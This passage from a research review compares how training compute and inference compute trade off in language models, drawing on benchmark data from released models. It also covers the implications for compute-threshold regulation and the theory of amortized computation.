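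### Combining techniques

If every technique worked independently, their spans would add up to nearly five orders of magnitude for each kind of compute, excluding sampling with easily checked answers. Villalobos and Atkinson put the practical limit at two to three orders of magnitude. They confirmed that the effects of two techniques can sometimes add up fully, but they considered this a special case and expected a third technique to add little.

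Techniques interfere with each other when they work in the same way. Overtraining and pruning both produce a model with fewer parameters, so a model that is already small for its ability has less to remove. Overtraining and tree search combine well because overtraining changes the network, while tree search changes how the program uses it. Their spans add up to 2.8 for training and 2.3 for inference, which is within the suggested range. By the same reasoning, tree search and repeated sampling probably overlap, since both generate alternatives and select among them.

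The limit of two to three orders of magnitude assumes that answers are hard to check. When answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson thought a combination of techniques might span six orders of magnitude or more. The combined savings may be smaller on tasks that a system can't solve in steps.

Small-scale experiments by Roberts and colleagues support combining overtraining with repeated sampling, but they don't show over how many orders of magnitude the combination would let developers trade training compute against inference compute.

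How far a developer can trade training compute against inference compute also depends on where the model starts. Villalobos and Atkinson placed GPT-3, Chinchilla and Google's PaLM near the middle of the combined range. Their developers could still have saved inference compute by pruning or overtraining the models, or used more of it through search or long reasoning. Developers now routinely overtrain models and train them to reason at length, so they have already used part of the range in both directions.

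### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues compared a wider set of techniques by expressing each one's benefit as an equivalent increase in training compute. They took a model trained with compute C, added an improvement such as a web browser or a better prompt, and measured its new score. They then estimated C′, the training compute needed to reach the same score without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain, so a gain of 10 means the improvement raises the score as much as using ten times the training compute would.

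The gains were calculated from other researchers' published results. Many are lower bounds because they come from cases where a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger one without it. The table's last column is relative to the same model without the improvement.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools such as a calculator and search engine | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
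| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tasks | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | About 10 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | Over 26 on one mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Agent that searches, tests and revises programs | Over 10 on one programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |

A compute-equivalent gain leaves out inference compute, so it doesn't measure how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. The tool-using model improved with no increase in inference compute and almost no increase in training compute, so it is an example of a better method rather than a trade-off. In the other rows, the comparison also has to include the compute needed to run the larger model.

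With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained with about 26 times as much compute. The larger model also uses about 26 times as much compute per token, so a 200-fold increase in the smaller model's inference compute brings it to about eight times the larger model's. The exchange rate is therefore at most 0.6. For chain of thought, generating ten times as many tokens with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model takes only slightly more compute than a direct answer from the 540-billion-parameter one, so the rate is close to zero.

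Both rates probably favour inference too much. The larger models had to answer without the technique, as in Snell and colleagues' test, and chain of thought usually helps larger models more. The largest PaLM model was also trained on too little text for its size, so it outperformed the smaller one by less than its training compute should have allowed. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the chain-of-thought estimate with newer models that were probably better trained, they found much smaller gains.

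The measure can also produce implausibly large numbers. For a model fine-tuned on scientific text and combined with voting over many answers, extrapolating from the original model's scores gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH. Davidson and colleagues think the extrapolation has failed when it gives such figures. On a benchmark where ordinary training barely helps, any improvement appears equivalent to an enormous amount of training. They also warn that researchers tend to publish the benchmarks on which their methods do well, and they suspect that the combined gain from several techniques is well below the product of the separate gains.

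### Reasoning models and the missing estimate

Villalobos and Atkinson couldn't measure a span for chain of thought because models in 2023 either used it or didn't. Reasoning models have since made its length adjustable. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI estimated how much more training compute a model without reasoning would need to match one with it. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, then found the point on the curve that matched the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, o1 did as well as GPT-4o would have done with about nine times the training compute. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

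This gain comes from training the model to reason and from letting it write more before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the two effects. Each contributed roughly a factor of three, or about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Extended thinking multiplied the number of output tokens by 10 to 20.

These figures give a rough exchange rate for chain of thought. If a developer tripled training compute by increasing parameters and training text equally, the larger model would need about 1.8 times the compute per token. The original model, thinking for 10 to 20 times as many tokens, would then use about 6 to 11 times the larger model's inference compute, which is a rate of 1.5 to 2. A later check in MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* roughly agrees, putting the rate between 1 and 2.

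The estimate is very uncertain. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Benchmark contamination and other improvements between the two models could also affect the result. The gain varies with the task. With the largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on a mathematics competition as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning improved scores on most of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked, but about a tenth showed essentially no gain.

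### Ord's rule of thumb

In Ord's summary, ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute, though the gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude. This is an exchange rate between 1 and about 2. An earlier version of the argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests counting each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of pretraining, a rate of 1.4. It bases the range on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so Ord's rule summarises their results and is not a separate measurement.

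The rule is easy to overextend. Forethought gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs that uses 10,000 times the inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. That increase is larger than Villalobos and Atkinson thought techniques could usefully trade for training compute unless answers were easy to check. Forethought acknowledges that many methods plateau, but notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. Those are different models, however, so part of o3's better performance came from its training.

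In a later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord equates a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute with a 100-fold increase in training compute, or 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training. He attributes this rate to both Jones and Epoch AI, but Jones's own rate would give only about a 225-fold increase in inference for the same increase in training.

The essay also estimates how much inference compute could replace reinforcement learning compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needed about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain, so using about 3 times the inference compute could replace using 10 times the reinforcement learning compute.

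Whether more reinforcement learning is worthwhile depends on how much a developer already does. Ord supposes that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning between o1 and o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, for a gain equivalent to using three times the tokens. The exchange rate was therefore about 13, measured against total training compute, so the extra training was well worthwhile. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the rate drops to about 0.6 if the gain is the same.

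Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by making longer reasoning useful, but questions the estimated slopes, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts and the lines pass through only a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as GRPO did. If o1's reinforcement learning slope had been twice as steep, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would have improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute.

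## Evidence from released models

Independent testers run most new language models on the same benchmarks and record how many tokens each one generates. Combined with estimates of training compute, these records show how training and inference compute trade off in systems far larger than those in the controlled experiments. But they are harder to interpret than the experiments, because the models differ in age, data and training methods as well as in compute.

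### Equal scores from different training budgets

In an August 2026 study for MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla tried to estimate the exchange rate between training and inference compute from such records. The study combines test results from Artificial Analysis with training compute estimates from Epoch AI. Ruiloba Portilla grouped the models into training compute bands half an order of magnitude wide, then sorted the results in each band by the number of output tokens. Averaging the ten best scores at each token level gave one curve per band.

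On GPQA Diamond, the curve for models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs reached 70% at 1.6 million tokens, while the curve for 10²⁵ FLOPs reached it at 111,300 tokens. These totals cover a whole run of the benchmark, or about 8,100 and 560 tokens per question if each model answered the 198 questions once.

The token counts, 1.6 million and 111,300, differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, and notes that it fits the range of 1 to 2 that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023. The 1.4 also appears in the study's summary and conclusions, but 1.16 is the better figure because the token counts come directly from the curves.

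A smaller model uses fewer FLOPs per token, so even 1.16 isn't an exchange rate in compute. The size of the reduction depends on why the model's training took a tenth as much compute. The table converts the factor of 14.4 to compute under three assumptions.

| What the smaller model has less of | Its compute per token, relative to the larger model's | Its inference compute at 70% | Exchange rate |
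|---|---|---|---|
| Training text only | 1 | 14.4 times | 1.16 |
| Parameters and text equally | 0.32 | 4.6 times | 0.66 |
| Parameters only | 0.1 | 1.4 times | 0.16 |

The middle row uses the most natural assumption, and its rate of 0.66 is below the 2023 range. The rate would be higher if measured in chip time, because generating the smaller model's long answers also requires more reads from the KV cache.

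The width of the training bands adds more uncertainty, because two models in these bands could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. If parameters and text grew equally, the same token counts would give a rate anywhere from 1.8 down to 0.3.

### What else differs between the models

Judging by their length, the 560-token answers probably came from models without extended reasoning, and the 8,100-token answers from reasoning models. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in late 2024, so the small models that reached 70% are probably newer than many of the larger ones. They would have benefited from better data and methods, and perhaps from distillation from a larger model. In that case, longer answers closed only part of the gap, and the true exchange rate is higher than it appears from the table.

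Errors in the training estimates could bias the result in either direction. Most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute, and an estimate off by a factor of three puts a model in an adjacent training-compute band. Ruiloba Portilla names the shortage of data as the study's main limitation, because dividing the test runs by training compute, tokens and release date leaves few in each group. The benchmarks also lean toward science and tasks with checkable answers.

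Results are similar on one other benchmark, a test of reasoning over long documents. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOPs needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, which is a rate of 0.5 if parameters and training text grow equally.

### One family at two sizes

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of these differences. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day in 2025. The larger model used about nine times as much training compute but activates only 1.4 times as many parameters per token (5.1 billion versus 3.6 billion).

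In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose 5.15 times as fast with additional tokens as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the smaller model gained more from longer reasoning. The larger model generally gained more on harder benchmarks.

In these results, inference compute is a better substitute for training compute on the easier benchmarks, as Snell and colleagues found in their experiments with PaLM 2. Ruiloba Portilla concludes instead that it substitutes best on hard, long tasks. But if the larger model gains more from each extra token, its lead grows as both models generate more tokens, and the smaller model can't catch up this way.

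The ratios are not robust, because each slope comes from only two effort settings and a ratio of slopes becomes very large when the smaller model barely improves. OpenAI's chart of the two models covers answers of roughly 2,000 to 16,000 tokens on AIME 2025, so the effort settings span only about one order of magnitude. The training estimates also look odd, because under the 6ND formula they imply 25 trillion training tokens for the smaller model and 161 trillion for the larger one. Reinforcement learning or inefficient use of chips may partly explain these figures.

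A better-documented pair appeared in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models, Flash with 13 billion active parameters and Pro with 49 billion. DeepSeek trained Flash on 32 trillion tokens and Pro on 33 trillion, so pretraining took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for Flash and 9.7 × 10²⁴ for Pro, 3.9 times as much. DeepSeek tested each model without thinking and at two levels of thinking effort, high and max.

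| Test | Flash, high | Flash, max | Pro, high | Pro, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29.4% | 34.8% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Apex Shortlist (competition mathematics) | 72.1% | 85.7% | 85.5% | 90.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.4% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 53.5% | 73.2% | 80.4% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 56.6% | 56.9% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
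| SimpleQA-Verified (facts) | 28.9% | 34.1% | 46.2% | 57.9% |

On the first three tests, Flash at max effort matched or slightly beat Pro at high effort. Flash can write 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro before it uses more inference compute. DeepSeek limited the context to 128,000 tokens at high effort and 384,000 at max. If average answers also became three times as long, Flash reached the same scores with less training compute and less inference compute, so there was no trade-off. If Flash needed ten times as many tokens as Pro, the exchange rate would be about 0.7.

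Thinking did not make up for Flash's smaller size on the other tests. Pro without thinking scored 45.0% on SimpleQA-Verified and 59.1% on Terminal-Bench, beating Flash at max effort on both. Flash has 284 billion total parameters and Pro has 1.6 trillion, so the gap in factual knowledge fits the evidence that knowledge depends on total parameters.

When both models use max effort, the larger one scores higher but uses far more resources. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives Pro a score of 52 on the firm's combined index and Flash a score of 47. Flash generated 240 million tokens to complete the tests and Pro generated 190 million, but by the 2N estimate Flash used only a third as much compute. Flash cost about a tenth as much to run ($113 against $1,071), so the models differed much more in price than in FLOPs.

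### When the smaller model has the better recipe

A later training recipe can outweigh a difference in size, even within one company. Thinking Machines released Inkling, with 41 billion active parameters, in July 2026 and Inkling Small, with 12 billion, two weeks later. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026) reports index scores of 41 and 40, from almost the same number of tokens. Inkling Small scored higher on GPQA Diamond, 89% to 87%, but answered 31% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 40% for Inkling.

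Taken at face value, the two index scores imply that more than three times the active parameters were worth one point. A likelier explanation is that the developers trained the small model better, or on the larger one's output. (Index scores from different months aren't comparable. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47 in April and 40 in July.)

DeepSeek's next small model, from September, shows how quickly such differences can appear. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a rating of 3,471 in Codeforces programming contests, above V4-Pro's 3,348. On the security benchmark SEC-Bench Pro, the new model scored 62.8%, compared with 56.4% for V4-Pro and 30.9% for the earlier Flash. An analyst who compared V4-Pro with V4.1-Flash and ignored the five months between them would conclude that making a model larger wastes compute.

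### Where extra tokens stop helping

Ruiloba Portilla found that, among models released in each half-year, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and generally kept improving up to larger token budgets, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend. In most periods, the model that wrote the most tokens did not have the highest score.

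The points at the right of the curve come from different models, and a weak model can produce long outputs, so this kind of plateau doesn't show how one model would perform if it used more inference compute. To find a single model's limit, testers have to vary its inference budget and hold everything else fixed.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at the UK's AI Security Institute of six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the text grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could also submit up to 999 answers, and in some runs it received feedback on whether each was right. The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the new one.

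| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

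McFadyen and colleagues considered a model's score to have levelled off when a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point. On HealthBench, all six models had levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. The table shows only a small gain there because 10 million is less than 1.5 times the usual budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off first, but that test used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

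These curves overstate the performance a user would get, because an attempt counted as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model had no feedback and might have later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback raised the gain from 8.3 to 15.5 points.

A tight budget can also make a small model look weaker than it is. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) reported tests of V4.1-Flash on 84 simulated problems in scientific discovery. The model solved 32 at its default effort, with at most 16,384 tokens per call, and 57 at maximum effort, with up to 393,216. Its gap to a stronger model shrank from 46 percentage points to 17, so the budget accounted for most of the apparent difference between the models.

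### Smaller models, longer training

Developers have also been trading in the other direction, by overtraining smaller models. Ruiloba Portilla compared the parameter counts of released models with the Chinchilla-optimal counts for their training compute. The ratio of actual to optimal parameters was multiplied by 0.58 each year, halving about every 15 months. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the same compute, a model with 0.58 times the parameters is therefore trained on 1.7 times the tokens, so tokens per parameter roughly tripled each year relative to the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. One would expect this trend from companies that serve many users.

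Part of the measured overtraining may come from the shift to mixture-of-experts models. The study counts only the active parameters in these models, while the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter comes from models that use all their parameters for every token. DeepSeek V4-Pro has about 670 tokens per active parameter, 34 times the recommended ratio, but only 21 per parameter when all 1.6 trillion are counted. V4-Flash is overtrained on either count, with about 2,500 tokens per active parameter and 113 per total parameter.

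### Reinforcement learning as training compute

Nearly all of these comparisons use either total training compute or pretraining compute alone, so they don't show what reinforcement learning adds. Debate about its contribution still starts from OpenAI's September 2024 charts for o1, in which accuracy on AIME rose about twice as steeply with inference compute as with reinforcement learning compute.

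At those slopes, a gain that takes 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares both slopes with results from later releases. The inference slope also appears in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on AIME and in several OpenAI models' results on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute, which is close to the predicted slope.

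Ord also compared successive models. The tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3 cut the tokens needed for the same score to about a third, as the slopes predict. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, which would fit another tenfold increase. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, so this comparison can't confirm the rule. Any other improvement between the models would also have reduced the tokens needed.

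Ord concluded in late 2025 that developers could get little more from reinforcement learning without greatly increasing their total training compute. They had increased reinforcement learning compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total, because they started from so little. xAI's chart for Grok 4 already showed as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Another million-fold increase would multiply total training compute by a million. Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take roughly that increase, a figure that comes from multiplying two rough exchange rates. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which operators pay for on every query.

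Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, because the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total price. Epoch AI estimates that a given level of performance gets very roughly five to ten times cheaper each year. It also points out that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, so the early charts may understate what the method can do.

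Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that rising token use is also weak evidence that models depend on more inference. A model that completes a week-long programming project will generate more tokens than one that fixes a single bug, even if neither is substituting inference compute for training compute. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable increases in inference.

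The results of McFadyen and colleagues support that view. Across three generations of models, up to March 2026, the newer ones solved more tasks under the same token limits, and solved them more reliably on every benchmark except HealthBench. On four of six benchmarks, they also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they solved. Changes in training were still improving the models at a fixed inference budget, although these tests can't show whether the gains came from reinforcement learning or better pretraining.

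### Rules based on training compute

Several governments use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶, as did a US executive order that has since been revoked. MIRI's proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and require oversight of those above 10²². If inference compute can replace training compute, a developer could stay under such a limit and still offer a more capable system.

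In early 2025, Ord argued in an essay for Forethought that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of using compute thresholds, giving the example of a 10²⁴-FLOP model that performs like a 10²⁷-FLOP one. By October, Ord had softened the claim, writing that inference scaling complicates the use of thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean abandoning them.

The data on released models don't support the original example. The exchange rate alone would allow it, since at 14.4 times the tokens for each order of magnitude of training compute, making up for three orders would take about 3,000 times the tokens, less than the factor of 10,000 that Ord allowed. But Ruiloba Portilla's curves flatten long before that point, and models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. The most capable systems are therefore likely to remain above a threshold, since their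 developers can use long reasoning too.

There is good evidence for a weaker version of the concern. By the 6ND estimate, pretraining DeepSeek V4-Flash used a quarter of the compute set as the EU's threshold, yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at max effort the model reasons about as well as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. By the same estimate, V4-Pro's pretraining used 97% of the threshold. DeepSeek then trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning and distilled them into the final model, so whether V4-Pro exceeds the threshold may depend on how regulators count the compute used in those later stages.

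Thresholds are weakest against someone who needs only a few answers. Ord gives the example of someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, who might be able to afford 100,000 times the normal inference compute for a handful of queries. The plateaus are little reassurance about cyberattacks, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens per attempt.

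Overtraining has the opposite effect, because the extra training compute moves a company closer to the threshold. Inference used to create training data also counts toward the EU's total. Ord worries that a company could secretly build a better model by repeatedly using long reasoning to generate training data, since the EU's duties apply only once the company puts a model on the European market. Ruiloba Portilla found that falling inference costs make such a loop easier, but public data isn't enough to tell whether any company is running one.

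*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU, US and UK thresholds all leave out inference, and recommends keeping them as a first screen rather than a complete system of regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess risk. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOPs for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complicated. Another option is to regulate by measured capability, which EU law allows. The tests would need large token budgets, because a model that looks safe with 64,000 tokens may not be safe with 5 million.

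## Theory: computing in advance or at the moment of need

The exchange rate between training and inference compute varies widely from task to task. When the computation happens may help explain why. Training is amortized computation, which means a developer does it once and reuses the result for many queries. Search and long reasoning are online computation, which a system does for one query after it arrives.

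Similarly, a postal clerk can calculate the postage for each parcel as it comes in, or spend a morning making a price chart and then look up each price. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) applies the second approach to statistical inference, with algorithms that do extra work upfront so that later queries are quick to answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) uses game programs as an early illustration of the trade-off. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did most of its computation during play, evaluating more than 100 million positions per second. AlphaGo evaluated far fewer because much of the work had been done in advance, when its networks were trained.

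### When advance work pays

Suppose the advance work takes F units of time or compute and saves s units on each query. After n queries it has saved ns, so it reduces the total once n is greater than F/s. If the clerk needs two hours to make the chart, 30 seconds to calculate a price and 5 seconds to look one up, F is 7,200 seconds and s is 25 seconds, so the chart saves time overall after 288 parcels. The same rule gave the figure of 38 million moves, after which extra training lowers a Hex program's total compute.

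If a share u of parcels are unusual ones that the chart doesn't cover, and each of these takes an extra time e, the average saving falls to s − ue and the chart saves time overall only after F/(s − ue) parcels. If the clerk notices that a parcel isn't covered, e is only the 30 seconds it takes to calculate the price. Otherwise the clerk charges the wrong price, and correcting it might take five minutes.

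The mix of parcels can also change over time. If u starts at zero and rises by d with each parcel, the total saving after n parcels is sn − edn²/2. This rises to a maximum of s²/(2ed) and then falls, so the chart never gives a net saving if F is larger than that maximum.

| Parcels the chart doesn't cover | Parcels before the chart pays |
|---|---|
| None | 288 |
| 10%, and the clerk notices | 327 |
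| 10%, and the clerk doesn't notice | Never |
| Rising by 1 percentage point per 100 parcels, unnoticed | 370 |
| Rising twice as fast, unnoticed | Never |

In the fourth case, using the chart starts to lose the clerk time after about 830 parcels, so it would be better to make a new one. Noticing the unusual parcels makes a large difference, because the clerk can then use the chart for ordinary parcels and calculate the rest.

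The clerk can also apply the rule to each line of the chart. A line is worth preparing if the clerk expects to use it more than f/s times, where f is the work of preparing the line and s is the work saved each time it is used. The clerk should therefore prepare lines for common queries and work out rare ones when they arise.

### One case or the whole distribution

Jones pointed out that search only has to optimise for one position, while training has to optimise over the entire distribution of positions. The exchange rate of 1.2 in Hex doesn't show this difference because it compares proportional changes in compute, not absolute amounts. In the Hex example above, cutting training compute tenfold saved 38 million times as much compute as it added to each move.

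Unlike a chart, a trained network can answer queries that it never saw in training, because similar positions have similar solutions. A network with 500,000 parameters was enough for perfect play on a 9×9 board, even though there are about 4 × 10³⁸ ways to fill the board with two colours and empty cells. The compute needed for training therefore depends on how many queries there are and how much structure they share.

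Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a formal version. Each query x defines an optimisation problem, which is to find the y that minimises f(y; x). A conventional solver searches for the best solution, y\*(x), from scratch every time. An amortized method trains a model to predict the solution directly from x, using problems drawn from a distribution p(x). The amortization gap measures how far the model falls short of the true solution. One way to write it is as the average over p(x) of

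f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y\*(x); x)

where ŷ(x) is the model's prediction.

The savings can be very large. In one of Amos's examples, which uses a model of handwritten digits, a trained network solved 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while a general-purpose optimiser needed about 8 seconds to reach the same quality. Another network chose actions for a simulated humanoid robot about 1,000 times faster than an optimiser could. These ratios leave out the computation used to train the networks, which Amos warns is often more than solving the original problems would take. A specialised solver might also be much faster than the general-purpose one.

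Amos finds that amortization works best when the solutions are predictable, the range of problems is narrow and an approximate answer is enough. It works poorly when small changes in the problem produce very different solutions. If solutions can be checked quickly, the system can send the problems it got wrong to a slower solver.

Semi-amortized methods start from a learned prediction and improve it with a few steps of online optimization. AlphaZero similarly uses search to improve on its network's predictions. More training narrows the amortization gap for every query, while more search narrows it only for the current query.

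### Reuse and habit in people and animals

Psychologists have tested whether people reuse earlier work in this way. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, told 146 people about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. Each officer had a 70% chance of defecting if their superior had defected and a 30% chance if not. One question was whether a mid-ranking officer had defected, given what two subordinates did. A harder question was about the general at the top, and the answer to the first question was useful for working out the second.

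When people saw the easier question first, their answer to it partly predicted their answer to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When the harder question came first, there was no significant correlation. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster, relative to a similar control question, when the easier one came first. This is evidence of reuse, but the effect on answers was small, since the correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

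Gershman and Goodman also consider which results are worth storing. Results needed often are more worth storing than those needed rarely. Complex results save more time but take up more memory, and they aren't worth storing if a person can assemble them from simpler ones already in memory.

Animal research examines when animals use a stored answer and when they work out a new one. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to perform an action for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with something unpleasant. A moderately trained rat then performs the action less, but a rat trained for a long time carries on as before because its habit reflects the food's earlier value.

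*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) explains this with a rule for when an animal should plan. Habit provides a quick estimate of each action's value and of how uncertain that estimate is. Planning gives a more accurate estimate but takes time. The animal should plan only if the expected benefit is greater than the reward it could earn in that time. For example, a rat that earns two pellets a minute loses half a pellet by planning for 15 seconds.

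Better information has value only when it could change the choice. As training makes the habitual estimates more certain, planning is less likely to change the choice, and the animal stops planning. But if two actions are almost equally good, even a small error in the estimates could lead to the wrong choice, so the animal keeps planning. This fits experiments in which animals with two equally valuable options stayed sensitive to a change in the reward even after long training.

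The model assumes that planning gives perfect information, which Keramati and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues write in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) that it is still unclear how the two systems interact when people have to act quickly. The rule is still a useful addition to the break-even calculation, where F/s is an average over many queries. An operator who can estimate a model's uncertainty could use the rule to decide query by query whether further reasoning is worthwhile.

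Animals can combine stored results with new computation in a single decision. *Caching mechanisms for habit formation in Active Inference* describes simulated agents that stop evaluating a plan as soon as it has a more than 90% chance of being the one to follow, based on their stored experience. Otherwise, they finish the calculation and store the result for next time.

### Turning search into training

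Developers can train a model on the results of computation done at the moment of need. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes one version of this, called expert iteration. As in AlphaZero's training, a slow tree search (the expert) and a fast network (the apprentice) improve each other in rounds.

Each round moves work from search into the network, but the network doesn't capture all of the benefit of search. AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from the results of millions of searches, yet it was still about 2,130 Elo points weaker without search, which is a large amortization gap.

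Distilling a language model can mean training a student model on a teacher's full reasoning or on its final answers alone. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares the two. A student that learns from the full reasoning still has to write out its own reasoning for every query, though it may use less compute per token. The reasoning itself moves into training only if the student learns to answer directly.

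Several papers report progress toward direct or much shorter answers. *System-1.5 Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to skip or shorten unimportant steps. On grade-school mathematics problems, it matched ordinary chain-of-thought training with 91% fewer tokens. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), models improved at mathematics and graph colouring while writing fewer intermediate tokens. *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025) distils a reasoning model into a six-layer network small enough to judge results in a live search engine, with some loss of accuracy. These are narrow tasks with many similar queries, so they suit amortization.

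A model may still reason when its thinking mode is turned off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) reports answer lengths for Qwen3-8B before and after training on the output of a thinking teacher. With thinking off, the original model wrote about 3,700 tokens per answer and the trained versions wrote between 14,000 and 18,600, compared with about 17,600 for the original with thinking on. The trained models had apparently learned to reason in the answer itself, so little or no compute had moved from inference to training.

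### A written skill in place of repeated reasoning

The results of work done in advance can go into a model's instructions instead of its weights. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent study records of 35 to 50 earlier tasks and write a short set of rules, called a skill. They then added the skill to the instructions of GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off. One rule for customer service was not to look up an account until the customer had given either an email address or both a full name and postcode.

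| Test | Success without reasoning | With reasoning | With the skill, no reasoning | Tokens with reasoning | Tokens with the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 56.7% | 71.3% | 78.7% | 3,723 | 832 |
| Spreadsheets | 44.7% | 61.3% | 56.0% | 3,291 | 831 |
| Telecom support | 19.2% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 2,143 | 597 |
| Retail support | 32.5% | 35.0% | 40.8% | 1,615 | 565 |

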